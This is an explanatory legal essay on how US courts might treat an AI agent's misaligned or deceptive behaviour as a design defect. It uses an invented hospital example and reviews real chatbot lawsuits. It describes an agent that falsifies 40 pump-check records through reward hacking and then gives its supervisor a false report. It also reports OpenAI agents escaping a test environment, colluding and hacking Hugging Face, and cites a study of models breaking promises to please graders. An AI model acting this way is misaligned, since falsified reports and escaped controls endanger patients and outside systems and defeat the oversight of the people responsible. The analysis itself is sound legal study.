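# How courts could decide that an AI system's goal-directed behaviour was a design defect

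## The law and the technology that such a case depends on

Product liability law makes companies pay for injuries that their defective products cause. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges have made much of it case by case, so the rules differ between states. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of the law called the *Restatements of Torts*, which help lawyers keep track of these differences. (A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation.) Courts do not have to follow the Restatements, but many borrow from them.

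The right to sue a manufacturer one has never dealt with is fairly modern. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to the motor car. In the nineteenth century an injured person could usually recover only from a seller with whom they had a contract, so the buyer of a bad car could sue the dealer but an injured pedestrian had no claim. *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century decision, removed the contract requirement for claims of carelessness. Mass production then led courts, from the 1960s, to hold makers responsible for defective goods without proof of carelessness. The removal of the contract requirement matters a good deal for AI systems, because the person a system hurts is often not the customer who bought it.

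### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute's current Restatement on product defects, the 1998 *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, sorts them into three categories, each with its own legal standard.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's plan. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass, while the other bottles on the line are fine. A design defect is a fault in the plan itself, so every copy has it, and it makes the product unreasonably dangerous. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk that is not obvious, or to give them adequate instructions.

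Software fits this scheme a little awkwardly. Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so few defects resemble the cracked bottle, though a file corrupted during installation might. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) accepts that the distinction between design and manufacturing defects does not fit AI neatly, and argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would help claimants, since courts apply strict liability most readily to manufacturing defects. However, a developer's training data shapes every copy of the model it sells, so inadequate data looks more like a design defect.

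### Strict liability, negligence and the burden of proof

Strict liability is responsibility for a defective product without proof that the maker was careless. Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take. In the exploding bottle example, the claimant has to show the crack under strict liability, but under negligence would also have to find a careless step somewhere inside the bottling plant. That difficulty was one reason courts adopted strict liability.

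In design-defect cases, strict liability and negligence are more alike than their names suggest. Judging a design unreasonably dangerous requires comparing it with something, and Sharkey reports that most courts now have the jury weigh a design's risks against its benefits in some form, which is close to asking whether a reasonable company would have chosen the design. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, predicts in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. If Calo is right, claimants would be worse off, but perhaps less so in design cases than in others, because a design claim already involves much of the same proof.

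Under either rule the claimant carries most of the burden, and has to persuade the jury that each element is more likely true than not. In a strict-liability claim those elements are, roughly:

- the defendant is in the business of selling the product;
- the product was defective when it left the defendant's hands;
- the defect caused the injury;
- the claimant suffered a loss that money can compensate.

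An injury alone proves none of this. Open Casebook, a site for legal textbooks, gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop in a car that, as far as anyone could tell, was working properly. The words "when it left the defendant's hands" need some care with software, because a developer may change a model many times after selling it, and the claimant has to say which version was at fault. The defendant normally has to prove its defences, for example that the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the harm. A few states also require the maker to prove part of the argument about design.

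Claimants do not always need to explain how an AI system works internally. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. The inference is strong where a sound product would never do that. It is much weaker evidence of what the maker should have built instead, which many states require the claimant to prove in a design-defect case.

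### The stages of a lawsuit

A US civil case starts when the claimant files a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims. The case then goes through the stages below, unless the parties settle or a judge ends it first. The order varies somewhat, and judges often rule on expert testimony and on summary judgment at about the same time.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
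| Motion to dismiss | The defendant argues that the claim fails even if every alleged fact is true | The judge |
| Discovery | Each side demands documents and data from the other and questions witnesses under oath | The parties run it; the judge settles their disputes |
| Ruling on experts | One side asks the court to exclude the other side's expert | The judge, in federal court under Rule 702 |
| Summary judgment | One side argues that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide | The judge |
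| Trial | Both sides present evidence and argument | The jury finds the facts and gives a verdict; the judge decides what evidence it hears and instructs it on the law |
| Appeal | The losing side argues that the trial court made an error | A panel of judges, which hears no new evidence |

A jury decides whether a design was defective, whether it caused the injury and how much the claimant should receive, but only if the claim survives several rulings by a judge. In each ruling, the judge is supposed to leave genuine disputes of fact to the jury. A judge who thinks the claimant's evidence is weak must still send the case to trial if a reasonable jury could believe it.

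Defeating a motion to dismiss settles very little. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a chatbot case in which a federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss the design-defect claim. The court left open whether the chatbot's design was defective. A claimant who gets past this stage gains discovery, which is worth more against an AI developer than against most manufacturers because the developer holds nearly all the training records, test results and logs.

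When many people sue the same company, courts can also group their cases. The California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) did this in February for suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The order covers only how courts will manage the cases, not whether ChatGPT is defective. Most civil cases in the United States settle before trial, which is one reason a new kind of claim can go years without a verdict to cite.

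### How a model comes to behave as it does

The systems at issue run on large language models. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. It computes those probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which no programmer sets by hand.

Training sets the model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly, so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually came next. A model trained this way can continue a maintenance log very convincingly, whether or not anyone did the maintenance.

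Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person grades each attempt, and the training software changes the model's weights so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. The grade is a proxy for what the developer wants, and sometimes a poor one. If the grader can check only whether a form is complete, training will reinforce any behaviour that completes forms, including making up the entries. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend.

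Two further layers, the system prompt and the harness, shape what the system does after training. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer, or the organisation using the model, places ahead of everything a user types. It changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, permissions and checks. A model on its own can only produce text. When that text contains a request to open a record, for example, the harness opens the record and returns the contents to the model, which then produces more text. This loop continues until the work is finished. A model and a harness working in this way make up an AI agent.

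An AI system may therefore produce a harmful output that nobody programmed it to give. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) gives the example of MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched in 2024 to advise businesses. It told owners that they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment, though nobody at City Hall had written code instructing it to give those answers. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) lists instability among the typical traits of such systems, meaning that the same prompt, or a rewording with the same meaning, can lead to different behaviour on different trials. A court therefore cannot infer from one bad run how often a system fails, or from one good run that it is safe.

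The layers often have different owners. The developer trains the model, while the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use, may write part of the system prompt and decide what the agent can access. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts told Bloomberg it is unclear whether the company that built the model or the business that used it is to blame for a rogue agent. An essay in Lawfare places responsibility on the developer, because whoever chooses the training data and the safeguards is generally best placed to reduce the risk. That seems right for faults that come from training, but it is less obvious for faults that a deployer's own instructions or permissions brought out.

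### Goal-directed, misaligned and deceptive behaviour

Three terms describe the conduct at issue, and an observer can apply their definitions without deciding whether the system has a mind.

A system's behaviour is goal-directed when the system chooses and adjusts its steps to reach an outcome. The evidence for this is a pattern of taking another route to the outcome when one is blocked. A thermostat's behaviour is a very simple example. The term applies whether or not the system is conscious.

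Misaligned behaviour is goal-directed behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test hacked into the platform Hugging Face, an incident that Farrar also reports. Deceptive behaviour is output that both produces a false belief in a person and serves the outcome the system is pursuing. Gabison and Xian define deception more broadly, as a tendency to induce false beliefs. Their definition would cover the MyCity chatbot's errors about tips, but nothing suggests that those errors helped it towards any outcome. A claimant who alleges deception has to show that the falsehood served an outcome the system was pursuing.

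Much of the law on dishonest conduct depends on a person's state of mind. Stanciuc notes that prosecutors using the main federal anti-hacking statute must prove intent, which is difficult when an agent acted without human direction. Stanciuc also quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warns that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human while "no one could be liable under current law". A design-defect claim avoids part of this difficulty because the jury judges the product, and the plaintiff does not have to prove that the software, or any employee of the developer, meant harm.

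Some scholars doubt that product law alone can cover every case. *Acting with AI* (2026) starts from the problem that harm may come about in a way that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. It would keep the ordinary rules on defects and warnings when the AI agent is purely a tool, and borrow from the law on independent contractors when a person and an agent plan together.

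### The pump-check example

The following case is invented, and so is every number in it.

A hospital buys an AI agent to schedule and record safety checks of its infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins at a set rate. The developer trained the model and built the harness, and has changed neither since the sale. During reinforcement learning, the model worked through simulated maintenance shifts. It received one point for each work order marked complete at the end of the shift and none for open orders. The scoring program checked only the record, so a false entry earned as much as a true one.

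In the system prompt, the hospital instructs the agent to schedule every check that is due, record the results and report any missed check to the supervisor. The harness lets the agent assign technicians, write to the maintenance record and answer messages from staff. It closes a work order whenever the agent marks it complete, without requiring a technician's signature or a reading from the pump. It also logs the agent's instructions, actions and written reasoning.

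Three technicians normally check 20 pumps each. One day 60 pumps are due, but two technicians are off sick and the third checks 20. The agent records all 60 as checked, so 40 entries are false. The developer's training scale would have given 20 points for an honest record of that day and 60 for the false one. That afternoon the supervisor asks whether technicians have checked every pump, and the agent answers that they have and that all 60 passed.

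That evening a nurse connects one of the 40 unchecked pumps to a patient and sets it to deliver 2 milligrams of morphine an hour, but it delivers 6. Over four hours the patient receives 24 milligrams instead of 8, stops breathing properly and suffers a lasting brain injury. Inspectors later find a worn part in the pump but cannot establish when the wear became bad enough to affect the flow. The patient, who never had a contract with the developer, sues it in federal court for selling a defectively designed product and for negligence. The court will apply the relevant state's liability law.

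On the patient's account, the agent aimed to close work orders, made false entries when too few real checks had been done, and gave the supervisor an answer that kept the orders closed. The developer could argue instead that the agent confused checks it had assigned with checks that someone had done, then repeated its own mistaken record to the supervisor. Both accounts fit the basic facts, but they differ in what the patient would have to prove about the design and in what the agent would do if the same day were repeated.

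Published reports show no court ruling on a defect of this kind as of early December 2026. The suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October raise the issue of agents that act deceptively against a user's intention, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits' primary charge as unfounded claims of safety.

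## Deciding whether the AI system counts as a product

A developer can end a strict-liability claim without defending its design. It can argue that it supplied a service, that the claim targets speech, that a federal statute bars the suit, that it never released the system to anyone, or that the claimant lost only money. It will usually raise these points in a motion to dismiss. In the invented pump-check example, the developer's strongest arguments are those about services and speech.

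### Product or service

Strict liability covers products but not services, so a patient injured when a scalpel snaps can bring a strict liability claim against its maker but not against the surgeon. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count as products if their distribution and use are similar enough.

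Courts traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Some of the legal authority for that hesitation is weak. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, cites a 1984 California case about a company that delivered programs on punch cards. The court decided that the customers were paying for services, but the case was about what the state could tax, which has little to do with who should pay for an injury.

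A stronger precedent for developers is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1991. Two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court refused to treat the information in the book as a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished them because it saw a chart as a technical tool, like a compass. It added that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. That remark was not needed for the decision, so it does not bind later courts, but lawyers for injured people could cite it to argue that an AI system is a product.

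More recently, some courts have considered whether individual functions of a piece of software are products, rather than classifying the whole. The leading example is MDL 3047, a federal proceeding in California that groups suits accusing social media companies of designing their platforms to addict teenagers. McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026) reports that the proceeding had over 2,200 active cases in February 2026 and describes the court's test as based on functionality rather than tangibility. In a 2023 decision, the judge declined to treat whole platforms as products and separately examined each function the plaintiffs challenged. Under this approach, a court can find that a parental control is a product without deciding whether Instagram as a whole is one.

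Other judges have considered only the broader question of whether a platform is a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts the federal decision with *Jacobs v. Meta*, also from 2023, in which a California state judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product" and dismissed a negligent design claim.

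In the pump-check example, the patient would do best to point to a particular function, such as the harness's automatic closing of work orders. This function does a similar job to a mechanical interlock, and an interlock that released too easily would clearly be a product. The training fault is a bit harder to present this way because users can't see a scoring rule on a screen, though its effects are in every copy of the model.

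The developer would reply that the agent provides a service because it does the work of a maintenance coordinator. Judges may find this argument more appealing as agents take over more of what employees do. But a washing machine does the work of a laundry and is still a product. The hospital received software that the developer could sell unchanged to any other hospital, and nobody at the developer exercised judgement about these 60 pumps. The service argument would be much stronger if the developer's staff had run the maintenance programme themselves, using the agent as a tool.

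### The ruling in *Garcia*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on whether a system built on a language model can be a product. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. The company argued that its chatbot was a service and that software is not a tangible good. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025).

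Conway accepted that courts do not generally treat ideas, information or words as products. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from "defects in the Character A.I. app", but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions within the app". The lack of an age check and of a way to report problems counted as alleged defects in the app. The complaint also objected to sexual conversations and to what the characters said about suicide, which look like expression. Conway reasoned that, even if the conversations harmed the boy, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A claimant can therefore include a system's words in the account of how the injury happened, provided that the defect is not in the words themselves.

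The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction "completely nonsensical". In his view, intangible things are never products. One of his objections is that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, so the two categories can't be separated. The objection has some force, since a missing age check is harmful only because of what it lets children reach. But a missing guard on a saw is harmful only because of the blade, and courts can judge the guard separately without much trouble.

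Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check if the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars the government from requiring one. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month later, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. His remaining objection, that designing an app is a form of expression, is unresolved.

Conway's ruling also let the mother pursue Google as the maker of a component, on allegations that Google had built the original model and helped integrate its models into the app. Goldman worries that any company supplying a language model could become strictly liable for whatever other firms build with it. The pump-check patient does not need this part of the ruling, because one company both trained the model and built the harness. If separate companies had done these, the patient would probably sue both.

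No higher court reviewed the decision. A defendant usually cannot appeal against a refusal to dismiss until the case is over, and in July 2025 the court denied a request for an earlier appeal. McGuireWoods reports that Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits, including *Garcia*. The decision is therefore one trial judge's opinion, based on allegations that were never tested at trial. Other judges may follow it if they find it persuasive, but it does not bind them, even in the same district.

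### The pending ChatGPT cases

The next important ruling may come from the San Francisco Superior Court, in the coordinated suits against OpenAI known as JCCP 5431. The court's order of 3 February covered twelve cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a judge had been assigned to all of them. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases before him, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). National Law Review notes that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service".

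The plaintiffs' lawyers have framed their case in a way that suits the feature-by-feature approach, perhaps deliberately. Their request for coordination lists human-like mannerisms, a memory that stores intimate details, and a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels. The memory is fairly easy to separate from the text of a conversation, but the tendency to affirm is much harder to separate because it consists of what the chatbot writes.

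*Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal case, concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025 after hundreds of hours of conversation with ChatGPT. His estate alleges that the chatbot reinforced his delusions. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit because of a state case over the mother's death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he refused on 13 April because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. His order decides only that the federal case may continue, but it means that a state judge and a federal judge could reach different answers about the same chatbot and many of the same conversations.

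Published reports show no ruling on product status in either proceeding as of early December 2026. A decision that ChatGPT is a service would weaken the pump-check patient's case, to a degree that would depend on the judge's reasoning. If the judge called ChatGPT a service because it supplies conversation, the patient could argue that an agent that schedules maintenance is different. If the judge decided that software is a service whenever it runs on the developer's computers, the patient might have to show that the hospital's agent ran somewhere else.

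### The Los Angeles verdict and the claim in negligence

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, and awarded millions of dollars. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the jury found the companies negligent in designing addictive features. Negligence concerns how the companies behaved, and a jury can find it without deciding that Instagram is a product, so the verdict does not establish that a social media platform is a defective product. SCOCAblog argues that California should extend product liability to platform features, which would be unnecessary if the verdict had already done so.

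The verdict is still useful to people injured by AI systems because it shows that a jury will hold a technology company responsible for a design choice. On 9 June the trial judge refused to set it aside or order a new trial. Meta has said it expects an appeal court to overturn the verdict.

Claimants therefore usually plead both strict liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) has separate counts of each for the same alleged design defect. If the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service, the strict-liability counts fail, but the negligence counts may survive. However, the claim that the judge dismissed in *Jacobs* was for negligent design, so a careful complaint would also accuse the company of carelessness in general terms, without relying on the word "product".

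For a negligence claim, a court must first decide whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty to take care. Conway found a duty in *Garcia* because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. OpenAI disputes that it owed a duty in a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

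The pump-check patient has an easier argument than the shooting victims. Hospitals check pumps to protect the patients who will be connected to them, so an injury to such a patient is about the most foreseeable result of a false record. The patient would then have to prove carelessness, perhaps by showing that the developer rewarded completed orders without checking whether anyone had done the work. In a design case, proving carelessness may take little more evidence than a strict liability claim would.

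### Speech and Section 230

The First Amendment limits lawsuits as well as legislation, because a court that awards damages for speech uses state power to penalise it. Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive speech. Conway allowed the company to invoke that right but was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech.

Goldman finds it absurd to say that an AI system's output is not speech, since words strung together are speech by definition. He thinks a court could more sensibly ask who the speaker is. He seems to be right about the definition, and an appeal court would be taking a large step if it held that a readable paragraph was not speech because of how a computer produced it. But the point may not decide many cases. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* observes that even if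 outputs are speech, courts will still have to separate claims about expression from claims about design and missing safeguards.

Trial judges disagree about whether that separation works. In *Angelilli v. Activision*, a court in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, partly because "addictive" seemed to be another word for engaging, and engaging expression is fully protected. But in the Los Angeles case, where Meta relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that protects platforms' editorial judgements, the judge answered that *Moody* did not address harm caused by a platform's design features rather than its content. Until appeal courts take up the question, a claimant's prospects will depend a good deal on which judge hears the case.

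Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online company as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It has often protected social media companies because their users write the posts, but a language model generates its own text. A developer could argue that this text derives from other people's writing in the training data, though the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner considers that argument difficult to sustain when the model produces something new. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared to distance AI companies from Section 230 at a Senate hearing in 2023, and the statute has not been central to the injury suits against them so far.

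Section 230 would hardly help the developer in the pump-check example, because the model produced the 40 false entries, even though the hospital supplied the instructions and the list of pumps. The speech defence depends on how the patient describes the defect, and it matters here that the system is an agent.

### Why an agent's acts are easier to reach than a chatbot's words

An agent can delete a file or send a payment directly, whereas a chatbot can injure someone only through a person who reads its output and then acts. A judge would probably not treat a command that opens a valve as protected expression merely because an operator typed it, and a command from a model seems no different. Chambers reads *Garcia* as a ruling on the chatbot's architecture and operation, not on the expressiveness of individual messages. On that reading, a claim about an agent's actions fits product liability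 better than the claim Conway allowed.

The pump-check case shows the limits of this argument. Closing a work order is an act with its own effect, because it takes the order off everyone's to-do list. Yet the nurse used the pump in a hospital whose records were false, and the supervisor did nothing because the agent had answered that all 60 pumps had passed. People believed false information and someone was hurt, which is very close to what happened in *Winter*, the mushroom encyclopedia case, and the developer would certainly cite it.

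The patient could reasonably reply that a maintenance record is part of the equipment for running a hospital safely, and that staff use it much as a pilot uses a chart. The agent's entries were also statements of fact rather than ideas or opinions. But the encyclopedia was factual too, so the patient would have to rely mainly on what the record was for.

Alleging deception creates a difficulty, because the answer to the supervisor may be the most striking evidence that the agent was trying to close orders at the expense of the truth, but it is also the part of the case that looks most like speech. The patient could respond by arguing that the defect lies in the training and the closing function, and offering the answer as evidence of how the system behaves. The First Amendment does not generally prevent a court from considering words as evidence of something else. A judge who accepted *Garcia*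 would probably let this version of the claim proceed, but one who agreed with Goldman probably would not.

### Sale or distribution

Strict liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. The Restatement's rule covers leasing a product and giving one away to promote a business, so a developer gains little by arguing that its customers pay a subscription or use a free version. The hospital in the example bought its agent, so the patient can easily show that there was a sale.

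The requirement matters much more for systems that a developer keeps to itself. A company that runs an unreleased research model on its own computers has not supplied it to anyone. If the model escaped its test and damaged someone else's systems, in an incident like the one at Hugging Face, the victim might well have no strict-liability claim, however bad the design. The victim could still argue that the company ran its test carelessly.

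Public authorities have other options. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's October suit against OpenAI includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. A state attorney general can object to how a company tested an agent without showing that anybody bought it, but that does not give an injured person a product claim.

### Purely financial loss

Under the economic loss rule, a claimant whose only loss is financial generally cannot recover it through product liability law, even if the product was defective. The Supreme Court applied a version of this rule in 1986, in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval*, where faulty ship turbines had damaged only themselves. The Court held that the companies that had chartered the ships had to rely on contract law, reasoning that commercial parties can negotiate over who bears the risk that a product will not work. States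 differ in the exceptions they allow.

This rule will apply to many failures of AI agents. An agent that orders the wrong stock or invents figures in a budget may cost a business a lot of money without injuring anyone or damaging any property. Whether the rule applies is less clear when an agent deletes data, because courts disagree on whether data is property that can be damaged.

People with such losses have to use contract law or consumer statutes, which have their own definitions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered claims of this kind in its *Order on Motion to Dismiss, Kahn v. Anthropic PBC*, from November 2026. Subscribers alleged that a paid plan for Anthropic's Claude gave them less use than advertised, and sued for misleading advertising and breach of contract, among other things. The judge rejected Anthropic's argument that the subscriptions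 were neither goods nor services under one California consumer statute, and let part of the case continue. Because the judge was interpreting that statute, the ruling does not make Claude a product under strict liability law.

The pump-check patient suffered a brain injury, so the rule does not apply. The patient can also claim medical costs and lost earnings, because these follow from the physical injury. The hospital, however, would normally have to rely on its contract if it sued the developer for the cost of rechecking the other pumps.

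### Proposals to settle the question by statute

Legislators could settle whether AI systems are products or services. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but Congress has not enacted it. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. It would also make deployers liable in some circumstances, such as when they substantially modify the system.

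In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, proposed a model bill for state legislatures. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would make every "frontier AI model" a product under a state's liability law. A developer could not avoid that status by arguing that the model is intangible, that it learns, or that customers receive it as a service. The bill would also treat harmful outputs as the product of the model, whether or not anyone foresaw them, and would remove any defence that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. Removing that defence may matter as much as product status in cases of misaligned behaviour.

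Whether the bill would cover the pump agent is uncertain. Under the bill, a frontier model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing death or other serious harm if it operated without meaningful human control. The definition excludes a model that a developer designed and deployed only for one well-defined task in a constrained setting. The developer would argue that recording pump checks fits this exclusion. The patient would answer that the model can write, plan and deal with staff, and that the definition depends on what a model can do. The patient would probably win this point if the developer had adapted a general-purpose model, but the developer might win it if it had trained a small model only on maintenance work.

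The developer could not shift responsibility by pointing to the hospital's system prompt. Under the bill, a developer stops being the manufacturer only if it proves that somebody else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary prompting and configuration do not count as alteration.

The bill leaves some of the other obstacles in place. A state legislature cannot override the First Amendment or Section 230, so a developer could still raise both. A court could also read the bill as either covering or excluding unreleased models. It would apply wherever a resident of the state suffered the harm, even if the developer had never offered the model there, but it would leave the question of defect mostly to existing doctrine and does not expressly remove the need for a sale or distribution. The bill would apply only to harm on or after its effective date, so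 a patient injured before then would have to rely on existing case law.

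## Stating what the defect in the design is

If a hospital employee had made up the 40 pump checks, the patient could sue the hospital without examining the employee's training, because employers are generally liable for wrongs that their staff commit at work. No such rule covers AI agents. Gabriel Weil, quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, says a company would be liable for an employee who hacked another firm, but when an agent does it "the law treats it very differently, at least for now".

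The patient therefore has to say what is wrong with the product by connecting the agent's behaviour to decisions that people made. Saying "it lied" isn't enough, because that only describes what the agent did, and nobody at the developer wrote code telling it to falsify records.

### Decisions a claimant can challenge

| Decision | What the claimant would allege | What would help to prove it |
|---|---|---|
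| Training objective | The scoring rewarded an outcome that a model could reach dishonestly | The scoring program, and training records showing that dishonest attempts earned reward and became more common |
| Training data | The tasks taught the wrong lesson, or left out situations that arise in real use | The tasks themselves, and tests of the model in the situations they left out |
| System prompt | The instructions pushed the system towards the harmful conduct, or omitted an obvious limit | The wording in force on the day, who wrote it, and runs with different wording |
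| Permissions | The harness let the agent take a dangerous step without anyone's approval | The harness's settings, and logs of the step |
| Monitoring | Nothing checked for conduct that the company knew might occur, or staff ignored the alerts | The monitoring software, the alerts, and records of who saw them and what they did |
| Release | The company sold the system despite what it knew | Test results and internal messages from before the sale |

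In each case the claimant also needs evidence that the design decision made the harmful behaviour more likely. An exploitable scoring rule is weak evidence of this if the training records show that the model never exploited it during training.

A strict-liability claim is hard to base on monitoring or release, because it concerns the product's condition when the company sold it. A harness that lacks any check on false entries is already faulty when sold. An employee who ignores an alert a year later may be careless, but that doesn't change the product's condition at sale. The decision to release is also conduct, so a claimant would mostly use it to prove negligence.

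The system prompt raises a different difficulty because the customer may have written it. The developer would then say that any fault was the customer's.

### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident

A developer has already traced misaligned behaviour to its own decisions in public, and in some detail. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability got out of the isolated environment that was supposed to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company identified four patterns of misalignment:

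- reward hacking, since the agents were looking for answers online instead of solving the tasks;
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible;
- unauthorised communication between agents that were supposed to work separately;
- agents adopting goals from one another's messages.

OpenAI looked for the origins of these patterns in training. In one example from its technical report, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that this kind of cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also rose sharply. OpenAI believes they grew out of training in which it had encouraged agents to cooperate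 through an approved tool.

The test itself made persistence more dangerous. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for stopping safely when a task is broken, which suggests that its earlier training did not reward this enough.

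A claimant would hope to find this kind of evidence in discovery, but it leaves causation uncertain. OpenAI showed that the behaviour became more common while training was rewarding it, and wrote only that this "may have contributed" to what happened later. Training a second model without those rewards and comparing the two would be much stronger proof, but it would be very expensive, and a claimant could not do it without the developer's data and computers.

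OpenAI also blamed missing safeguards. The test lacked the system prompts, harnesses and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses for customers. OpenAI later found that these safeguards make such conduct far rarer. It also had software that monitored written reasoning in many of its training runs, but had not turned it on for these evaluations.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In late May, according to the technical report, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff linked it to the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on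 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began within days. The managers responsible for the response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

OpenAI concedes in its public statement that some of these signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but its technical report, published the same day, uses "could have". "Should have" is close to an admission of carelessness, while "could have" means only that an earlier response was possible.

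Hugging Face has not taken any of this to court. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said at the end of July that the company would not take legal action "at this time". He asked OpenAI to publish the records of what the agents had done and, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, to commit $100 million. The model mainly responsible was an unreleased research prototype, so Hugging Face would probably have had to sue for negligence. The advice to let the run continue on 27 June would have been central to its case.

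### Whether training teaches a model to side with its grader

OpenAI's findings leave open whether training taught the models particular tricks or a broader tendency to do whatever scores well. The answer affects how much a claimant has to find. If the tendency is broad, a model could falsify pump checks even if no training task involved falsifying anything.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for such a tendency in saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, trained the copies further on invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other set reversed the two. They then gave each model a coding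 task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise.

A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% after reading that it rewarded honesty. An early copy broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. What the copy read about the grader therefore made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The models showed a similar pattern in a test of whether they would falsify reports to a regulator.

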